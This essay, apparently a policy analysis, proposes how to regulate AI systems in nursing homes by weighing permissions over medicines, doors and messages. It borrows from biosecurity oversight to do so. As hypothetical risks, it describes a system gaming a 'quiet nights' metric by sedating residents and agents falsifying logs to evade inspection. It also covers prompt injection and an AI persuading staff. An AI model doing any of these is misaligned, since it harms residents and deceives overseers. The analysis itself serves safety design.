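Under the chemical weapons treaty, a drug's legality depends on what its owner intends to do with it. American nursing homes may not restrain residents for convenience. A regulator could combine these rules by forbidding anyone to use the AI system to sedate, confine or isolate residents for the benefit of the home.

This ban does not prohibit the sleeping tablet or the night lock themselves. It is clear how the ban applies if a manager writes, "Keep the east wing quiet on Saturdays, we're short of staff," but unclear if nobody gave such an instruction. For instance, a system that the home scores on quiet nights might learn to keep residents drowsy. No person intended to sedate them, and it is hard to say whether the system did.

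The treaty has a partial remedy, because it also asks whether the types and quantities of a chemical fit the stated purpose. An inspector could compare nights when the home is fully staffed with nights when it is short of staff. If the system gives sedatives to 12 residents on the first kind of night and 21 on the second, their medical needs are unlikely to be the whole explanation. (They could be part of it, since people who wait an hour for help do get more distressed.)

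A sensible regulator would probably use all three tests. The ban on a purpose could apply to everyone, and a short list could cover powers that no home needs, such as delaying letters. Reviewers could then focus on powers over medicines and doors.

### Permissions that pass alone and fail together

A reviewer still needs some way of weighing benefit against risk. A simple rule is to grant a permission if its benefit $B$ is greater than the probability of abuse $p$ times the harm $H$ that abuse would do:

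$$B > pH$$

The break-even probability is therefore $p = B/H$. Above it, the permission does more harm than good on average.

All the numbers below are invented. The unit is a good day, which is one day of ordinary life for one resident. Only benefits to residents count, so an easier shift for the staff adds nothing to $B$. Abuse takes one good day from each of the 100 residents for every day it lasts. For records, the harm is mostly lost privacy, and the assumed damage is five good days per resident.

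| Permission | Benefit per year | Days of abuse before someone stops it | Harm | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read records | 100 | 5 | 500 | 20% |
| Time medicines | 200 | 20 | 2,000 | 10% |
| Lock doors | 60 | 10 | 1,000 | 6% |
| Handle messages | 40 | 4 | 400 | 10% |

Suppose the probability of abuse is 2% a year. Each permission then passes easily. The four harms add up to 3,900 good days lost, so the expected loss is 78 good days a year, against a benefit of 400.

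That addition is wrong if one system holds all four permissions, because each abuse in the table ends when somebody notices it. A sedated woman can't complain, but her daughter will hear her slurring on the phone. A man locked in his room can call his son, and a woman whose messages go unanswered can ask why at the front desk. A system that controls the medicines, the doors and the messages can sedate a resident, lock her in her room and hide both from her daughter by writing that she had a lovely week.

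If this combined abuse lasts 250 days, the harm is 25,000 good days and the expected loss is 500 a year, which exceeds the benefit of 400. The break-even probability falls to 1.6%, so the system fails even though each of its permissions passed separately.

The value of a permission therefore depends on what the system can already do. If $S$ is the set of permissions it has, a reviewer should add another one, $m$, only if

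$$B_m > p\,[H(S \cup \{m\}) - H(S)]$$

Control of messages brings 40 good days whether it is considered alone or added last. Alone, it carries an expected loss of 8, but adding it last raises the total expected loss from 70 to 500. Locks may matter less than these figures imply, because a sedated resident doesn't try the door. Sedation and control of messages might be enough without locks.

Nobody has measured the real values of $p$ or $H$, and the result is sensitive to both. If someone discovered the combined abuse after 150 days, the system would pass. The formula also gives no weight to power that nobody abuses. If $p$ were zero, any system would pass, but Pettit would still say that whoever controlled the system dominated the residents.

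### Splitting the permissions

The home could leave the messages to its staff, or buy two systems from different companies, one for messages and one for everything else. The table uses an assumed 2% chance of abuse per system per year.

| Arrangement | Benefit | Expected loss | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system with all four permissions | 400 | 500 | −100 |
| One system, with staff handling messages | 360 | 70 | 290 |
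| Two systems that go wrong independently | 400 | 86 | 314 |
| Two systems, where half of all abuse affects both | 400 | 289 | 111 |

If the two systems are independent, splitting is the best choice, because both will rarely be abused in the same year. If $c$ is the chance that abuse of one system comes with abuse of the other, the expected loss from splitting is $78 + 422c$. For splitting to be better than leaving the messages to staff, $c$ must be below about 8%.

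That condition is hard to meet. An intruder who steals the password to one system may not have the password to the other, so $c$ could be low. Two products built on the same AI model may share its faults, which would make $c$ higher. A manager who controls both systems can abuse both, so $c$ is close to 1 and splitting them gives almost no protection. Having staff handle messages gives some protection from the manager, because a staff member might tell a family what is going on.

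Separate systems can also affect each other, even when they have different owners and neither is faulty. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that reviewing permissions one at a time misses this. One agent may write something that another reads, or approve access that it doesn't have itself. Suppose the medicine system writes "settled, not up to visitors" in a resident's notes, and the message system passes this on to her daughter. The resident is then cut off even though the message system worked correctly.

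Parisel proposes a way to find such connections before anyone switches the systems on. The method arranges an organisation's resources as a tree and scores the distance between two of them as

$$d = F \times 2^{-(2D+1)}$$

Here $D$ is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both, and $F$ ranges from 1 to 2 depending on how sensitive they are. In the care home, medicines and records both belong to the clinical department, at depth 1, so the distance between them is between 0.125 and 0.25. Medicines and family messages share only the home, at depth 0, so their distance is between 0.5 and 1. A security officer sets a threshold, and the method flags pairs of agents that can influence each other across a distance at or above it. Parisel treats any direct channel between two agents as running both ways, because a reply can carry instructions back.

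The method would flag the two systems in the home at any threshold up to 0.5. But the score measures how far apart two resources are in the organisation, and Parisel says it doesn't measure how severe an action would be. A regulator would still have to know that sleep, locks and silence are a worse combination than menus and laundry.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* is a simpler limit on combinations that is already in use. Under this rule, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, or it can change things or communicate with the outside. The rule defends against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent reads. The invented system breaks the rule because it reads emails from outside, sees medical records and controls doors. A care version might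 let a system have only one of the powers to sedate, confine and isolate. Like Meta's rule, it would be easy to check but would sometimes forbid a harmless combination.

### What biology can teach

Bloomfield and colleagues draw four lessons from decades of American research oversight, and all of them have some application to the care home.

They want clear rules that leave little room for local judgement, because reviewers have often had to apply phrases like "reasonably anticipated" to fields they didn't know. They think such rules are possible for pathogen data because its risks are technical and fairly narrow. The risks in care are broader, so the lesson only partly applies. A care home can require that every message be delivered within five minutes, but nobody can write an equally clear rule for when a frightened woman needs a sedative.

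The judge should be neutral, which means someone who is not hostile to scientists and does not pay them. In care, neutrality rules out the home, the AI's supplier and any insurer that saves money when residents need fewer staff. It probably also rules out a relative who pays the bills.

Applicants should get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and be able to appeal. The NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide, and scientists have complained that some of their decisions look arbitrary. A care home would need faster decisions than a laboratory, because a resident in pain can't wait even a week. In biology the scientist who wants permission makes the appeal, but in a care home the resident has the most reason to appeal. She may be asleep, so a relative or an independent visitor has to be able to do it for her.

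Finally, the rules should cover everyone, not just people with government grants. This lesson applies best to care, because a resident is no safer in a home that takes only private payers, and an old woman whose son runs the same software in her own house may be less safe.

The select agent programme offers evidence that licensing can have an effect. Anderson-Samways and Acharya report that it suspended or revoked the registrations of 10 organisations from 2003 to 2016. About 300 were registered in 2016. From 2014 to 2021, the programme received 113 requests to carry out potentially restricted experiments. Of these, 20 met the definition of a restricted experiment, and the programme refused eight of the 20. All three former officials interviewed for the study thought that registration worked.

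Officials tend to think well of their own programmes. Refusals show that the programme acted, but it is harder to prove that it prevented an accident. The evidence on how much the rules burdened scientists is mixed. One researcher faced a year's wait for registration. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, more than 20% of scientists working with these agents said the rules affected their collaborations, and about 40% said they had spent research money on security. A later literature review found contradictory evidence on whether the rules had held back research.

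Anderson-Samways and Acharya conclude that AI regulators should license the riskiest development work as well as the finished product, and should combine checklists with case-by-case judgement. They admire the Canadian system, which requires a licence for controlled work with any human pathogen and a plan for the risks of engineered pathogens. The most sensitive agents, which face stricter rules, account for only 0.2% of the regulated work. A similar licence for care might set light rules for a system that only reads records and strict rules for one that handles both medicines and messages.

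Some of the strictest select agent rules would suit a care home well. *Trimming tiers* describes ongoing checks that staff are still suitable, in which colleagues report worrying changes. A home could run the same checks on anyone who can change the AI system's settings. Laboratories must also put at least three security barriers around the most dangerous agents. A home could reasonably put three barriers around the system's controls, but not around its residents, because that would imprison them.

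### Where the comparison breaks down

A pathogen has no goals. It can evolve, but it can't recognise an inspection or clean up the records afterwards, as the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to do. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) says of science in general that "nature is honest", meaning that an experimenter may misunderstand the world, but the world isn't trying to mislead anyone. Methods developed for subjects that don't try to mislead need some changes before anyone uses them on AI systems. The system should have no access to the care home's logs, and someone should check on the residents as well as the logs.

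Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, hold that AI systems are agents only "by projection", meaning that people read agency into them. This difference remains even if AI systems don't really have goals, because a log that a system has falsified is just as useless to an investigator. The difference can also help residents, because an AI system might refuse a manager's order to sedate them.

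A care home can also withdraw an AI's permissions more easily than biologists can withdraw published knowledge, so biologists have to decide earlier and with less evidence. The home can let the system schedule medicines for ten residents for a month, see what happens, and switch it off. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) recommends giving an agent minimal authority, explicitly and only when needed. For example, the power to lock a door could expire every morning.

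This advantage disappears if the home dismisses its night nurses because the system works so well. A regulator could require the home to practise managing without the system, just as a water plant could be required to practise manual control.

The most serious difference is that almost every ability used in care can also do harm. In *When All Research Is Dual Use* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022), Sam Weiss Evans argues that the same is true of research, so lists of known threats have "very limited, though still essential, utility". Evans gives the example of a drug company that had built AI models to predict toxicity. When its researchers set the models to look for more toxic molecules instead of less toxic ones, they found 40,000 probably lethal molecules in under six hours. A system that works out which medicine times keep a resident most alert could just as easily work out which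 keep them least alert.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis nevertheless want to apply the seven categories of dual-use research to AI. One category covers work that makes a population more susceptible to a disease. They compare this to people's growing reliance on AI, which makes abuse of it more serious. Of the seven categories, this one comes closest to covering a carer's power. They also admit that the biological guidelines used vague phrases such as "highly unlikely but still credible", that experts disagreed about risks and benefits, and that general-purpose models have no particular purpose against which to measure a benefit. Governments also had less influence over AI companies, which seldom rely on public grants.

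That last problem is smaller in care, because public programmes pay for many nursing home places and can attach conditions to the money. The home's system also has a specific use, so its benefits are easier to estimate than those of a general chatbot. On balance, the procedures of life science oversight seem worth borrowing, especially its licences and neutral judges, but its lists of dangerous things are much less useful here.

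### Would restriction cost lives?

King warns that broadly suppressing dual-use abilities could impede medicine and public health, and it could impede care in a care home too. In the invented example, residents would lose 200 good days a year if the system were not allowed to time medicines. They would lose about that many waiting for approval if it took as long as the slowest select agent registration.

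The benefit could also be much larger than the table assumes. Suppose better timing prevents one death a year and so saves another 600 good days. The total benefit would then be 1,000 good days, and even the single system with all four permissions would pass if compared with having no system, because its expected loss is 500. But two independent systems would bring the same benefit with an expected loss of 86. The American panel on enhanced pathogens asked whether an equally effective method was safer, and that test correctly favors the two systems.

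The objection is therefore a strong argument against withholding a useful ability, but a weak one against separating it from others. In the example, the home can remove most of the danger by giving up message handling, which provides a tenth of the benefit, and it may be able to do so without giving up anything.

Emergency exceptions need more caution in a care home than in biology. Bloomfield and colleagues would relax their data controls in an outbreak, but a care home's typical emergency is a night with too few staff, which is when the home has the strongest motive to sedate people. Doors should unlock in a fire, but a staff shortage is a bad reason to relax the rules on sedatives.

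### Does human approval become a formality?

It often will, for the same reason as at the Hwaseong water plant. If each resident gets six doses a day, a nurse who spent 20 seconds approving each dose would need three hours and twenty minutes a day. Review boards may have a similar problem, as *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) says they may have to handle far more proposals once AI systems write them.

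King says that an approver needs enough information, time, authority and competence to intervene, and that a nominal approver creates only an "illusion of accountability". King also cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. These losses were especially common in tasks that involved making decisions.

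A care home can reserve human approval for the few decisions that need it. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) suggests explicit, logged human authorisation for any irreversible intervention that an AI system starts. Sedation wears off, so a care home would need a wider rule, perhaps covering the first dose of any "as needed" sedative and any lock on a resident who has asked to leave. That might come to five or ten decisions a day. The approver should see the resident before deciding, because two people who read the same misleading note are likely to make the same mistake.

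If approvers catch a share $q$ of abuses before they do any harm, the expected loss from the single system falls to $500(1-q)$. Catching one abuse in five would reduce the loss to 400, which equals the benefit, but approvers would need to catch about 83% to do as well as two independent systems. Separation doesn't depend on a tired nurse paying attention at night, so approval is better as an addition to it than as a substitute. Neither helps much if the nurse reports to the manager who wants quiet residents.

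### Does limiting access leave persuasion untouched?

An AI in a care home would keep some of its power over residents even if the home removed every permission except reading records and talking. It couldn't control medicines or lock doors, but it could still tell a nurse that a resident seems agitated and might benefit from something to help her sleep. It could also tell the resident that it's icy outside, which might keep her from going out.

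Persuasion can also undo the home's separation of permissions. If the message system can persuade the nurse to give a sedative, it in effect controls medicines too. That raises $c$ in the formula for two systems, and if $c$ is above 8%, the home would do better to leave messages to its staff.

Limits on access still make persuasion harder. A system that can't read the records can't use them to find out which residents have no visitors or which daughter feels guilty. A resident can still ask her son whether it really is icy if the system can't hold back her messages. Families can insist on hearing from her directly, by phone or in person, and not only through the system's summaries. These measures help less if the resident has dementia and believes whatever she heard last. Much then depends on how the developer trained the model and whether anyone tested its honesty with people like her.
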